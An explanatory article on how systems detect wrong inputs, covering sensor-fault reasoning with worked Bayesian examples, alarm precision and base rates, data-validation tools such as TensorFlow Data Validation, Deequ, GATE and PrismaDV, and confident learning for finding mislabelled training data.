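# Can AI systems tell when their own inputs are wrong? Methods of data validation and provenance

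## What a system needs in order to know that an input is wrong

Data validation and data provenance are two groups of methods for checking whether the information a computer system receives is correct. Data validation automatically tests data against stated rules or past data before a system uses it. Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people or programs have done to it since. Both matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because an AI system has access to the world only through its inputs, meaning anything it takes as given, such as sensor readings, rows in a table, training examples, documents and results from software tools. A system can process an input correctly and still reach a false conclusion because the input was false, out of date, faulty or planted.

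Several fields have worked on detecting wrong inputs. Database researchers write rules that tables must obey and catalogue how tables break them. Control engineers check whether sensors have failed. Security specialists look for forgeries and break-ins, and machine-learning researchers look for mislabelled training examples. All these concerns apply to language models that search the web and call other programs, because they take in text and numbers from sources that nobody has vetted.

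### What an input means and whether it is true

Interpretation is working out what an input implies about the world, assuming the input is correct. Reliability is the probability that the input, or its source, is correct. A system can be very good at interpretation and have no way to judge reliability.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost on 3 December 1999, had software that was meant to shut off the engines when its touchdown sensors signalled contact with the ground. Tests after the loss showed that the sensors could produce a false signal as the legs unfolded, while the craft was still descending. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) names the resulting engine shutdown as the most probable cause of the loss, though nobody can be certain without telemetry from the descent. If so, the software correctly interpreted the signal as meaning contact. It had no instruction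 to clear spurious signals first, although sensors on moving parts commonly produce them. A system test could have exposed the flaw, but the sensors were wired incorrectly during that test and nobody repeated it with the right wiring.

To know that an input is wrong, a system needs to represent what happened separately from what the sensor reported. In *Sensor Validation Using Dynamic Belief Networks*, Nicholson and Brady (2013) tracked a robot through a laboratory that light beams divided into regions. They used a belief network, which is a model of uncertain quantities and the probabilities that link them. The network had one variable for the actual crossing of a beam and another for the crossing that the sensor signalled. When the model treated signals as essentially accurate, it had no possible explanation for contradictory signals and rejected the evidence. It could handle them once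 Nicholson and Brady allowed some probability that the sensor would miss a crossing, report the wrong direction, or signal a "ghost" crossing that never took place. They then added a variable for whether the sensor was working or defective, so that the model could attribute a contradiction to a fault and carry that diagnosis forward in time.

Text has the same gap. *From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models learn to seek information, separates three judgments about retrieved evidence: whether a passage supports a claim, whether the evidence gathered is enough for the answer, and whether the source is trustworthy. A fabricated passage can support a claim and help make the evidence seem sufficient.

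### Kinds of error

A household thermometer can illustrate the main kinds of error. Random error scatters readings around the true value, so the display flickers by a few tenths of a degree. Systematic error pushes every reading the same way, as when someone mounts the thermometer above a radiator. A stale value was once right but is now out of date, as when a phone app still displays last night's temperature because the connection dropped. Deliberate error is caused on purpose, for example by a tenant who holds an ice pack to the sensor to get the heating on.

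Different kinds of error call for different remedies. Averaging a hundred readings cuts random error to about a tenth if the errors are independent, but it does not remove a constant bias, such as that of a thermometer mounted near a radiator. A stale value can pass every plausibility test, so the system has to check its age. Deliberate error is the hardest to catch, because the person behind it can learn how the check works and choose a value that passes.

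*A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) defines 35 types of error in tables and illustrates them with an invented company. Some are random, such as small timing faults in the company's clocks that make some salaries fluctuate by tens of dollars between payroll runs. Others are systematic, such as salaries recorded in dollars in a column meant for euros. People also enter fake values in forms to protect their privacy. The catalogue distinguishes a data error, where the stored value doesn't match the world, from an error indicator, a pattern that suggests an error but needs judgment. The row for the company's head of security contains one of each. His salary of 205,000 is an outlier, since colleagues typically earn 40,000 to 80,000, but it is correct. The error is in his department number, which is recorded as 10, an existing department, although he belongs to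 department 30.

Faults also differ in whether they come with an error signal. A loud fault comes with one, such as an error message or a missing value, as when the thermometer's display goes blank. A quiet fault is a wrong value in the expected format with no error signal, as when the display stays at 21 degrees through a cold night. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) applies these terms to software tools, calling a timeout loud and a returned number that is off by 20 to 60 percent quiet. Kraishan finds that language-model agents notice far fewer of the quiet faults.

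Sensor engineers draw nearly the same line. Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari (2026), in *Tureis*, a fault detector for smart homes, separate fail-stop faults, which shut a sensor down, from non-fail-stop faults, which leave it running and producing wrong data. They list five common patterns of the latter:

- An outlier is an isolated reading outside the expected range.
- A spike is a short run of readings that changes much faster than it should.
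- High noise is scatter well beyond the usual variance.
- Drift is a slow, progressive shift away from the true value.
- A stuck-at fault replaces the true reading with one fixed value for some stretch of time.

A sensor with a stuck-at fault reports a fixed value that can lie inside the normal range, so a check of minimum and maximum may never catch it. If a motion detector transmits only when something moves, a dead detector looks the same as an empty room unless the system also expects a regular signal that the detector is working.

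A systematic units error destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, supplied navigation data in English units when the specification called for metric. According to NASA, the error caused noticeable navigation anomalies during the cruise to Mars, but the project never investigated them far enough to find the cause, so it did not correct the trajectory.

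### The stuck sensor

We can calculate how a possible fault affects a conclusion. Suppose a leak detector on a basement floor reads "yes" for water and "no" for dry. The probability of water is 10 percent. A working detector is right 90 percent of the time, whether the basement is wet or dry. There is also a 20 percent chance, regardless of whether there is water, that the detector is stuck on "yes". The detector reads "yes".

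Someone who ignores the possible fault applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to a working detector:

P(water | yes) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 50%

With the fault in the model there are four situations to weigh instead of two.

| Detector | Water | Probability of the situation | Probability of "yes" in it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
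| working | yes | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.072 |
| working | no | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.1 | 0.072 |
| stuck | yes | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 1 | 0.020 |
| stuck | no | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 1 | 0.180 |
| **Total** | | 1 | | **0.344** |

The two situations with water contribute 0.092, so a single "yes" raises the probability of water from 10 percent to 0.092 / 0.344, or 27 percent. The two with a stuck detector contribute 0.2, so the same "yes" raises the probability of a fault from 20 percent to 0.2 / 0.344, or 58 percent. The probability of a fault rises so much because a stuck detector gives "yes" every time, while a working one would give it only 18 percent of the time.

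The 20 percent starting chance that the detector is stuck cannot come from the reading, because a working detector and a stuck one give the same "yes". If that chance is 1 percent, a "yes" makes water 48 percent probable; if it is 50 percent, water is 16 percent probable. The rise from 20 to 58 percent also depends on knowing beforehand that water was unlikely. In a basement that is wet nine days out of ten, the same "yes" would raise the probability of a fault only from 20 to 23 percent.

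Reading the same detector again hardly helps. Suppose the second reading is also "yes", the basement has not changed, a stuck detector stays stuck, and a working detector's errors are independent. A calculation that ignores the possibility of a fault now gives a 90 percent probability of water. Including that possibility gives a 31 percent probability of water and a 74 percent probability that the detector is stuck. A "no" would have been much more informative, since a detector stuck on "yes" cannot produce it.

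### What a check can rest on

Evidence about an input's reliability has to come from outside the input. It can come from an expectation about what the input should look like, based on validation rules, past batches or training data; from a second source, such as a redundant sensor or a separately written document; or from a record of origin, such as a signature or custody log.

The simplest expectation is that a quantity changes gradually. Lascarides, in *Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, gives the example of a robot whose battery meter has read 5, meaning full, twenty times in a row and then reads 0. If the robot's model allows only for small measurement errors, a sudden discharge is more probable than such a large error, so the robot infers that its battery is empty. One fix is to add a 3 percent chance that the meter reads 0 when the battery is full. Meter failure then becomes the better explanation,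 because a real discharge in one step is much less likely. This works for a momentary failure, but if the zeros continue, the robot again infers that the battery is empty. To handle a lasting failure, the model needs a separate variable for whether the meter is broken, and must treat a broken meter as likely to stay broken. The robot then assumes that the battery is running down at the normal rate.

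Expectations also count against surprising inputs that are true. Even on a day when the water does come, the calculation above gives it a probability of only 27 percent. *The Perils of Detecting Measurement Faults in Environmental Monitoring Networks* (2019) examines whether detection methods in sensor networks misclassify real but unusual events as faults. People face the same problem. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) describes a listener who hears that the Earth is flat, finds the idea very slightly more probable than before, and trusts the speaker less. This response is sensible if the listener's beliefs are sound, but a listener whose beliefs are wrong will lose trust in the sources that could correct them.

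A second source avoids some of this if it is independent, meaning that an error in one source does not make the same error in the other more likely. Suppose the basement has a second detector that is also right 90 percent of the time and cannot stick. If it also gives "yes", the probability of water rises from 27 to 77 percent. If it gives "no", the probability of water falls to 4 percent and the probability of a fault in the first detector rises to 69 percent. Flight software on the Boeing 737 MAX acted on a single faulty sensor without making such a comparison.

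When two sources disagree, comparing them does not always show which is wrong. *Sensor Validation using Bayesian Networks* (Mengshoel, Darwiche and Uckun, 2008) describes a spacecraft relay that a crew member commands to close, after which the feedback sensor reads "open". Either the relay or the sensor is stuck, and because both have a failure rate of 0.0005, the two explanations are equally probable. Diagnosing each part separately leads to the conclusion that both are broken, since the most probable state of each is "stuck open", but a double fault is about 2,000 times less probable than either fault alone. A comparison can also flag the wrong sensor. *Any Time Probabilistic Reasoning for Sensor Validation* (2013) describes a method that predicts each sensor's reading in a gas turbine from related sensors and reports a fault when the actual reading is too improbable. If one of the related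 sensors is broken, the prediction is wrong and the method reports a fault in a working sensor.

Further readings can break a tie between two explanations. In one of Nicholson and Brady's examples, a single object moves along a row of four regions with a beam at each boundary. The first signal implies a move from region one to region two, the next implies a move from region four to region three, and the model gives each explanation a probability of about 48 percent. Two more signals from the third beam, both consistent with the second explanation, raise the probability that the object began in region four to 95 percent. That figure assumes that false signals occur independently. A lasting defect in the third beam could have produced all three of its signals, a possibility covered by the extra variable for a defective sensor.

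A record of origin works differently, because it identifies the source and lets a system look up that source's past accuracy. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computes reliability from such a history. It initially treats every level of reliability as equally likely, so after c correct and w wrong reports, the expected reliability is (c + 1) / (c + w + 2). A source with no history gets one half, and a source with 17 correct reports and one wrong gets 18/20, the 90 percent used for the working leak detector. The 20 percent chance that a detector is stuck could similarly come from a maintenance log in which a fifth of detectors from the same batch had stuck. Counting correct and wrong reports requires someone to find out the truth afterwards, and for many inputs nobody does. A record of origin also helps a system avoid counting the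 same evidence twice. In the paper's calculation, a report that only passes on an earlier observation adds nothing, so ten copies of one reading count as much as one.

### How many alarms are real

A check that flags suspect inputs can itself be wrong, and three numbers describe its performance. Recall is the share of wrong inputs that the check flags. The false alarm rate is the share of sound inputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are wrong, and it is the number that matters to the people who handle the flags.

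Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 inputs are wrong, and a check has 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false alarm rate. The check flags 90 of the 100 wrong inputs and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged inputs are wrong, a precision of about 15 percent. The other 85 percent are false alarms, because the 5 percent rate is a share of the sound inputs, not of the flagged ones. A pass is more reliable than a flag. Of the 9,415 inputs that pass, 10 are wrong, or about one in 940, compared with one in 100 before the check.

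Changing one number at a time shows where the trouble lies.

| Situation | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1% of inputs wrong, 90% recall, 5% false alarm rate | 15% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 17% |
| False alarm rate falls to 1% | 48% |
| 10% of inputs wrong | 67% |

Perfect recall barely improves precision, because sound inputs so outnumber wrong ones that most alarms are still false. The last row also shows that a precision figure from one setting does not carry over to another. A developer who tests a check on data where a tenth of the entries are wrong will measure 67 percent precision, but a user who runs it on cleaner data will get 15 percent.

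*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, by Axelsson, makes this argument about software that detects break-ins. Axelsson assumed a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so two records in 100,000 showed evidence of an attack. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it could raise false alarms on only about one in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false alarm rate, cutting the detection rate to 70 percent lowers that share only to 58 percent. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff, but he judged from research on operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants that most people would lose faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false.

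How much precision a check needs depends on what happens when it flags an input. Precision of 15 percent is too low if every flag stops a production line, but acceptable if a flag only triggers a second, more expensive test. Suppose the second test also has 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false alarm rate, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's. Of the 585 flagged inputs, it flags 81 of the 90 wrong ones and about 25 of the 495 sound ones. Precision rises to about 77 percent, while combined recall falls to 81 percent. If the second test makes the same mistakes as the first, it flags all 585 inputs again and precision stays at 15 percent.

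## Check incoming data against rules and past batches

The most common form of data validation checks whether new data resembles earlier data that caused no trouble. It suits data that arrives in batches, such as a nightly file of orders. Large companies run thousands of data pipelines, which are programs that carry such batches from one system to another. The check should run when a batch arrives, before anyone uses it to train a model or make predictions.

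### From a sample to an alert

Suppose a taxi company receives a table of the day's trips every night, with columns for trip number, distance, fare and payment type. Its engineers could set up validation in five steps.

1. They profile a sample of good data. A program computes summary statistics for each column, such as its data type, its smallest and largest values, the share of missing values and the number of distinct values.
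2. They write a schema, which is a list of properties that correct data should have, or let software infer one from the profile. In this schema, trip numbers must be unique, distances must lie between 0 and 200 kilometres, at most 1 percent of fares may be missing, and the payment type must be "card", "cash" or "app".
3. A program tests each new batch against the schema.
4. If the batch fails, the program quarantines it, holding it back from the systems that would otherwise use it.
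5. The program alerts an engineer, who repairs the data, or changes the schema if the data turns out to be correct.

*Will This Data Break My Task?* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) calls such a set of executable rules a data unit test, by analogy with the small tests programmers write for pieces of code. A batch passes only if it satisfies every rule. Most rules concern a statistic of a whole column, because a computer can calculate that quickly even for billions of rows. A rule can also apply to only some rows, for instance by requiring an email address in 99 percent of the rows for completed bookings.

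Setting the limits is the hard part. If the longest trip in the sample was 83 kilometres, a limit of 83 will reject any longer trip, even a valid one. A limit of 10,000 would accept most trips recorded in metres by mistake. People also weaken rules to keep a pipeline running. *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems*, by Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues, describes engineers who declare a column of numbers to be text because any value can be stored as text. The type check then can't detect errors in that column.

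### TensorFlow Data Validation and Deequ

TensorFlow Data Validation is the data-checking part of TensorFlow, Google's open-source software for machine learning. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) reports that hundreds of product teams used it to check several petabytes of data a day. The software computes statistics for a dataset and infers a first schema from them. In an example from the TensorFlow introductory guide, a payment-type column contains the value "Prcard", which the schema does not list. The software reports the unexpected value and the share of the data it affects, under 1 percent. An engineer must then decide whether "Prcard" is a legitimate new value or an error to correct before training. The inferred schema covers only basic properties, and TensorFlow's developers expect users to review it.

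The software also compares training data with live data, the inputs a model receives once it is in use. The two can differ because separate programs often prepare them, or because the live data has changed since training. *Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a case at Amazon in which the language codes in one column changed from lower case ("en-gb") to mixed case ("en-GB"). A model trained before such a change would receive codes that were not in its training data. But some differences are legitimate. A model that predicts tips needs a column of past tips for training, but live data cannot contain that column yet. The engineer can mark the column in the schema as required only for training, which prevents a false alarm on every live batch.

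Amazon's Deequ is a library for writing unit tests for data. In one example, an engineer declares that review numbers must be unique, that the marketplace must never be missing and must be one of five listed countries, and that the year must not be negative. Deequ translates these rules into queries for Apache Spark, a system that spreads a calculation over many machines. Schelter, Lange and colleagues also designed Deequ to suggest rules and to look for anomalies in the history of a dataset's quality statistics (*Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, 2018). Tu and colleagues point out that Deequ and TensorFlow Data Validation, despite their different notation, both mostly test whether a column statistic lies between two limits.

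### A drift test

Data engineers use "drift" for any change in the distribution of data between batches, including a sudden one. Suppose the taxi company's payment types change as follows.

| Payment type | Earlier batch | New batch | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 60% | 45% | −0.15 |
| Cash | 30% | 40% | +0.10 |
| App | 10% | 15% | +0.05 |

For a column of categories, TensorFlow Data Validation can measure drift by the largest change in any one category's share, whether up or down. This is called the L-infinity distance, and here it is 0.15. The software raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold set by the engineer, so this batch would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.10 but not at 0.20. In the TensorFlow guide's example, the threshold is 0.01, and a change in the share of cash payments triggers an alarm by producing a distance of 0.044.

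A threshold as low as 0.01 makes sense only for large batches. Suppose the underlying share of card payments stays at 60 percent. With 10,000 trips a day, the difference between two days' card shares has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so chance moves the share by more than one point on about 15 percent of days. With a million trips a day, the standard deviation falls to 0.07 points, and a one-point change is almost certainly real. The change may still be harmless, since people might pay differently at weekends. TensorFlow advises that finding the right threshold usually takes knowledge of the subject and repeated trials.

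Comparing only consecutive days can miss a gradual shift. If the card share falls by half a percentage point a day, it drops from 60 to 45 percent in 30 days without ever changing by more than 0.01 from one day to the next. Comparing the latest batch with the original training data would reveal the shift.

The test can also miss a shift that affects many categories. Suppose a column has 100 equally common values, and 50 of them disappear while the other 50 double in frequency. Every share changes by only 0.01. The sum of the absolute changes, the L-1 distance, is 1 on a scale from 0 to 2, so a test based on it would easily detect the shift. For numeric columns, TensorFlow Data Validation offers the Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions.

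### Why engineers silence alarms

If a dataset has 20,000 columns and the test for each column has a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the tests will raise about 20 false alarms on a day when nothing is wrong. Because most batches are sound, false alarms can greatly outnumber real ones (see the base-rate calculation above). People who receive too many false alarms start ignoring alerts, a problem known as alert fatigue.

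*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system at Meta that notified the engineer on duty whenever the share of filled-in values in a column fell by more than 30 percent. It raised so many false alarms that engineers silenced the alerts. Some got better results by adjusting the threshold by hand, but this took so much work that they eventually abandoned the method.

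Several things contributed to the false alarms. Many columns were nearly copies of one another, such as separate columns recording whether someone had watched a video for one, two or five seconds, so a single event could set off a group of alarms. People also behave differently at weekends and on holidays, which makes an ordinary Monday look unusual next to a Sunday. And a model can tolerate many errors. Biessmann and colleagues give the example of models whose training pushes them to ignore most of their input columns, so a real fault in an ignored column has no effect on the predictions.

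Simply raising the thresholds would have been risky, because Meta frequently retrains its models on the latest data. If a new version of the Facebook app had no sound, models retrained during the fault would learn from corrupted audio data, and their predictions would become wrong again once someone repaired the app. The usual test of a retrained model may not catch this, because the data set aside for testing has the same fault. Blocking every doubtful batch wouldn't work either, because the models in use would soon be out of date.

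### Comparing summaries of many days

Shankar and colleagues first tried to improve existing tests by storing a summary of each partition (in their case, one day of data). They could then compare a new Monday's data with each of several earlier days instead of with Sunday alone or one overall average. This still produced too many false alarms, so they developed a method called GATE.

For every column and day, GATE records six statistics:

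- the share of filled-in values
- the mean
- the standard deviation
- the number of distinct values
- the share taken by the most frequent value
- the distance between that day's distribution and the previous day's

GATE expresses each statistic as a number of standard deviations from the column's average over the previous seven days. It then groups columns whose summaries tend to move together and averages the deviations within each group, which gives one row of numbers per day. It raises an alarm if the new row is too far from even the most similar earlier rows.

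Averaging can hide an isolated fault. If one column in a group of 50 deviates by ten standard deviations, it adds only 0.2 to the group's average. Meta could accept this because it aimed to prevent drops in model performance, and a fault in one column among thousands rarely causes such a drop.

Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two Instagram datasets, each covering about a month and more than 20,000 columns. They counted a day as corrupted if the model's performance or the rate of clicks had worsened beyond a set limit. With thresholds that gave 90 percent recall, GATE's precision was on average 2.1 times that of the baseline, an earlier method that also compared daily summaries. It was 2.9 times the baseline on the first dataset and 1.3 times on the second. The second left less room for improvement because 44 to 59 percent of its days counted as corrupted, depending on the limit, so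 raising an alarm every day would have given that same precision. The first dataset is more typical of Meta's pipelines, but it contained only about five to ten corrupted days, so the factor of 2.9 is a rough estimate.

The groups also helped engineers find out why one model's performance had dropped, after several days of searching had failed to explain it. Most of the model's more than 10,000 columns had at least one unusual statistic. Many column names in the group that GATE ranked as most anomalous referred to audio, which led the engineers to a bug affecting sound.

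### Learning rules from a pipeline's history

Tu and colleagues' method, Auto-Validate-by-History, uses the pipeline's past runs to choose the rules for each column and limits the total false alarm rate in advance.

Suppose the share of filled-in values in a column has averaged 0.90 over past runs, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A rule could accept anything from 0.85 to 0.95. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a value can fall far from its mean for any distribution, guarantees a false alarm rate of at most (0.01 / 0.05)² = 4 percent. Widening the range to between 0.80 and 1.00 lowers this maximum to 1 percent, but the rule would then accept a batch in which missing values had nearly doubled, from 10 to 19 percent. For statistics like this one, which average over many values, Tu and colleagues also use the normal distribution to get a much lower estimate of the false alarm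 rate.

The method generates many candidate rules in this way. To estimate what each would catch, it plants errors in copies of the column, using 60 variants of ten common problems. For example, it may blank out half the values or multiply every number by 100. It then adds rules one at a time, choosing whichever catches the most additional errors relative to its false alarm rate, until the combined false alarm rate reaches the user's limit. If a table has always had one row for each of the 50 US states, the method would probably choose the rule that the state column must have exactly 50 distinct values.

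Some statistics change steadily even when nothing is wrong. A growing website might log 100,000 visits one day, 103,000 the next and 105,000 the day after. In this case, the method applies its limits to the daily increases of 3,000 and 2,000. If the figures follow a weekly pattern, it can subtract the figure from seven days earlier.

The method was tested on 2,000 columns from Microsoft's pipelines, each followed over 60 runs. It had to accept the real next batch and reject a similar column from elsewhere. It had the best combination of precision and recall among more than 20 methods, and it typically used only two or three rules per column, few enough for an engineer to review. Its main assumption is that past runs were sound, so it would treat an error present from the start as normal.

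### Reading the code that will use the data

A rule that fits all past data may still be a poor guide to whether the programs that use the data will work. *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) gives the example of an invented travel company that uses rules suggested by Deequ. One night a batch of bookings passes, but a program that emails discounts to customers crashes because a completed booking has no email address. The next night the rules reject a batch because it contains two rare but valid values, the location "GER" and the guest category 3. The engineers release the batch, and a program that trains a model fails because it divides revenue by its standard deviation, which is zero in this batch.

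The requirements that mattered were implicit in the programs' code, so PrismaDV has a language model read that code along with a profile of the data. The model identifies which columns the program uses, finds the lines that process them and writes the assumptions behind those lines in plain English. It then turns each assumption into a rule for Deequ. Finally, PrismaDV discards any rule that does not run or that fails on the sample of good data.

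For their main test, Chen and colleagues used five datasets and 60 programs, about 12 per dataset. A language model wrote the programs, including explicit checks of their assumptions, and the researchers reviewed them. They made 25 corrupted batches per dataset by injecting errors into good data. They counted a batch as harmful to a program if the program crashed or one of its checks failed. They removed the checks before giving the code to PrismaDV. Testing each program on its dataset's 25 batches gave 1,500 decisions, 673 involving a harmful batch and 827 a safe one.

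Chen and colleagues report a recall of 14.4 percent for Deequ, 42.7 percent for TensorFlow Data Validation and 86.6 percent for PrismaDV with the language model GPT-5. Their published counts show that this "recall" is the share of safe batches that passed a test, not the share of harmful batches it caught. Their "precision" is the share of passed batches that were safe. The last three columns below give recall, precision and the false alarm rate as defined earlier, calculated from the counts with harmful batches as the wrong inputs.

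| Test | Published "recall" | Published precision | Harmful batches caught (recall) | Alarms that were real (precision) | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deequ | 14.4% | 65.8% | 83% | 45% | 84% |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | 42.7% | 65.1% | 68% | 49% | 57% |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 86.6% | 70.5% | 55% | 77% | 14% |
| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.0% | 76.1% | 71% | 68% | 28% |

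PrismaDV raises far fewer false alarms than the older tools, but with GPT-5 it also caught fewer harmful batches, missing 45 percent of them. Deequ rejected safe and harmful batches about equally often, so its alarms did not indicate whether a program would fail. With Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of GPT-5, PrismaDV caught more harmful batches but raised twice as many false alarms.

The test penalized Deequ for flagging some batches that did contain errors. Every batch had injected errors, including the "safe" ones, which were safe only because the program using the data could cope with them. An engineer responsible for that one program would consider an alarm about such a batch false, but someone who maintains the dataset for hundreds of users might want to know about the error. Tu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with high precision and low recall for both Deequ and TensorFlow Data Validation,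 possibly because the batches that should have been accepted in their test were real ones, apparently free of errors.

Harmful batches made up 45 percent of the test. If only 1 percent were harmful, as in the earlier base-rate example, PrismaDV's precision with GPT-5 would fall from 77 percent to about 4 percent.

It is unclear which part of PrismaDV accounts for its better results. GPT-5 also did poorly when Chen and colleagues simply asked it to write rules from the code and a data sample, rejecting 91 percent of the safe batches. Yet PrismaDV's overall score fell by less than one percentage point when they removed any one of three parts: its analysis of the code's data flow, its written assumptions or its rules about several columns. Much of the improvement may come from the final step, which discards rules that fail on good data. Chen and colleagues did not report a test without that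 step, but they observed that simple prompting often produced the right rule along with others that the good data already violated.

### A wrong value that passes every rule

Suppose a taxi driver enters a fare of 24.00 as 42.00. The value passes the rules because it is present, numeric and well within the allowed range. In a batch of 10,000 trips it raises the average fare by less than a fifth of a cent, so no comparison with past batches will detect it either. A wrong label in training data also passes if it is one of the allowed labels. Tu and colleagues found that randomly changed digits were among the hardest errors for their method to catch.

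An error that affects a whole column is much easier to find, even if each value is plausible. Tu and colleagues describe a case at Google in which a program began recording the age of web pages in hours instead of days, so a 30-day-old page had an age of 720. Some pages really are 720 days old, but an average age 24 times higher than the day before is an obvious warning.

Cleaning data can hide errors that would otherwise be easy to detect. Engineers often replace missing values with valid ones, because gaps can crash a program. Biessmann and colleagues note that the replacements often pass the checks that would have flagged the gaps. If the taxi company fills each missing distance with the average distance, its table looks complete, and nothing in it shows which distances were measured.

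Rules that compare columns can catch some errors that look plausible on their own. For example, a valid postcode may belong to a different city from the one in the next column. A fare of 42.00 would stand out if the recorded distance was only two kilometres. But if the trip was long enough for both the wrong fare and the correct one to be plausible, nothing in the table would reveal the mistake. The company would need a separate record of the payment, such as the passenger's receipt.

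## Screen training data for wrong labels and planted examples

Engineers can compare a live feed with earlier batches that caused no trouble. Training data is harder to check, because a model learns what to expect from the same examples that may be wrong. Suppose the training set for an image classifier has photographs of 100 dogs and 100 foxes, and people label every dog correctly but label 60 of the foxes "dog". A model that learns the pattern of these labels perfectly gives every fox a 60 percent probability of the label "dog". An engineer who flags each photograph whose label differs from the model's most probable one will flag the 40 correctly labeled foxes and miss the 60 mislabeled ones.

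Models can also memorise wrong labels, so that their answers agree with them. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, tested scores for detecting wrong labels on models that had fitted 99 to 100 percent of them. They measured the probability that a score rates a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random right one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. On a set of small photographs with many human labelling errors, standard scores, such as how badly the model's answer fits the label, reached 0.73 to 0.76. Their method uses each example's gradient, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to fit that example better, and reached 0.94 to 0.96.

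### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method that addresses both problems using only the given labels and a model's predicted probabilities.

1. Split the data into four parts. Train a model on three of them, let it predict the labels of the fourth, and repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that never saw it.
2. Set a threshold for each class. For "dog", this is the average dog probability of all the examples labelled "dog".
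3. Count each example under the class whose threshold it reaches. If it reaches several, choose the most probable class. If it reaches none, leave it out. The counts form a table of given labels against estimated true labels.
4. Scale each row of the table to match the number of examples with that label. The entries where the two labels differ now give the estimated number of errors.
5. Rank the examples whose labels differ by their margin, which is the probability of the given label minus that of the most probable alternative. People can then review the list from the lowest margin upwards.

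Suppose a dataset has six photographs labelled "dog" and six labelled "fox", and the model gives their labels these probabilities:

| Given label | Probability of the given label, for each photograph | Average (threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Fox | 0.80, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.60 |

The last photograph labelled "dog" has a fox probability of 0.75, which is above the fox threshold, so the method counts it as a fox. The last one labelled "fox" has a dog probability of 0.90 and counts as a dog. The photograph labelled "fox" with a probability of 0.45 reaches neither threshold, so the method leaves it out, although "dog" is its most probable label. The model tends to give foxes lower probabilities than dogs, and the separate thresholds allow for that.

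| Given label | Counted as dog | Counted as fox | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Fox | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Scaling the fox row from five counted photographs to six raises its one error to 1.2, so the estimated total is 2.2 wrong labels out of 12, or 18 percent. The suspect labelled "fox" comes first on the review list because its margin, 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, is lower than the −0.50 margin of the suspect labelled "dog".

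With these thresholds, the method also finds the 60 mislabelled foxes, provided the predicted probabilities are accurate. The 160 photographs labelled "dog" are 100 dogs with a dog probability of 1 and 60 foxes with a dog probability of 0.6, so the dog threshold is 136 / 160 = 0.85. No fox reaches that threshold, but every fox reaches the fox threshold of 0.4. The method therefore counts all 100 foxes as foxes and flags exactly the 60 wrong labels. If people had labelled every fox "dog", the labels would contain no sign that foxes were a separate class, and the method would flag nothing.

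Confident learning assumes that the chance of a labelling error depends only on the true class. In practice, people are more likely to mislabel a fox in fog than one in sunlight. Jung, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *MechDetect*, test for this kind of dependence in tables. They train one model to predict where the errors are and another on the same errors with their positions shuffled. If the first does better, the errors depend on the data. The test requires the locations of the errors, so it can help explain errors already found but cannot find them.

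### What audits have found

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied confident learning to ten well-known datasets, mostly to the test sets that researchers use to compare models. They estimated that, on average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method flagged 5,440 of 50,000 validation images. Five online workers checked each flagged image, and their votes confirmed 2,916 errors, or 54 percent of those flagged.

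Recall was much lower. When experts reviewed 1,000 ImageNet images that the method had not flagged, they judged 16 percent of the labels wrong. That puts the overall label error rate near 20 percent, so the method had found less than a third of the errors. More than half of the errors it missed were in images that fitted two labels equally well.

The study also showed that models learn people's labelling mistakes. When 34 models were ranked on only the ImageNet images with a clear correction, the model that came first under the original labels fell to 29th under the corrected labels, and the model that came last rose to first. There were too few of these images to change the overall ranking much.

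In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had all 50,000 images relabeled by trained annotators with the help of model predictions. They found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8 percent of images that show nothing from any ImageNet class. They did not count a label as wrong if it was one of several correct ones. A third of the images needed more than one label. Estimates of 6, 12 and 20 percent for the same images differ partly because the researchers defined an error differently.

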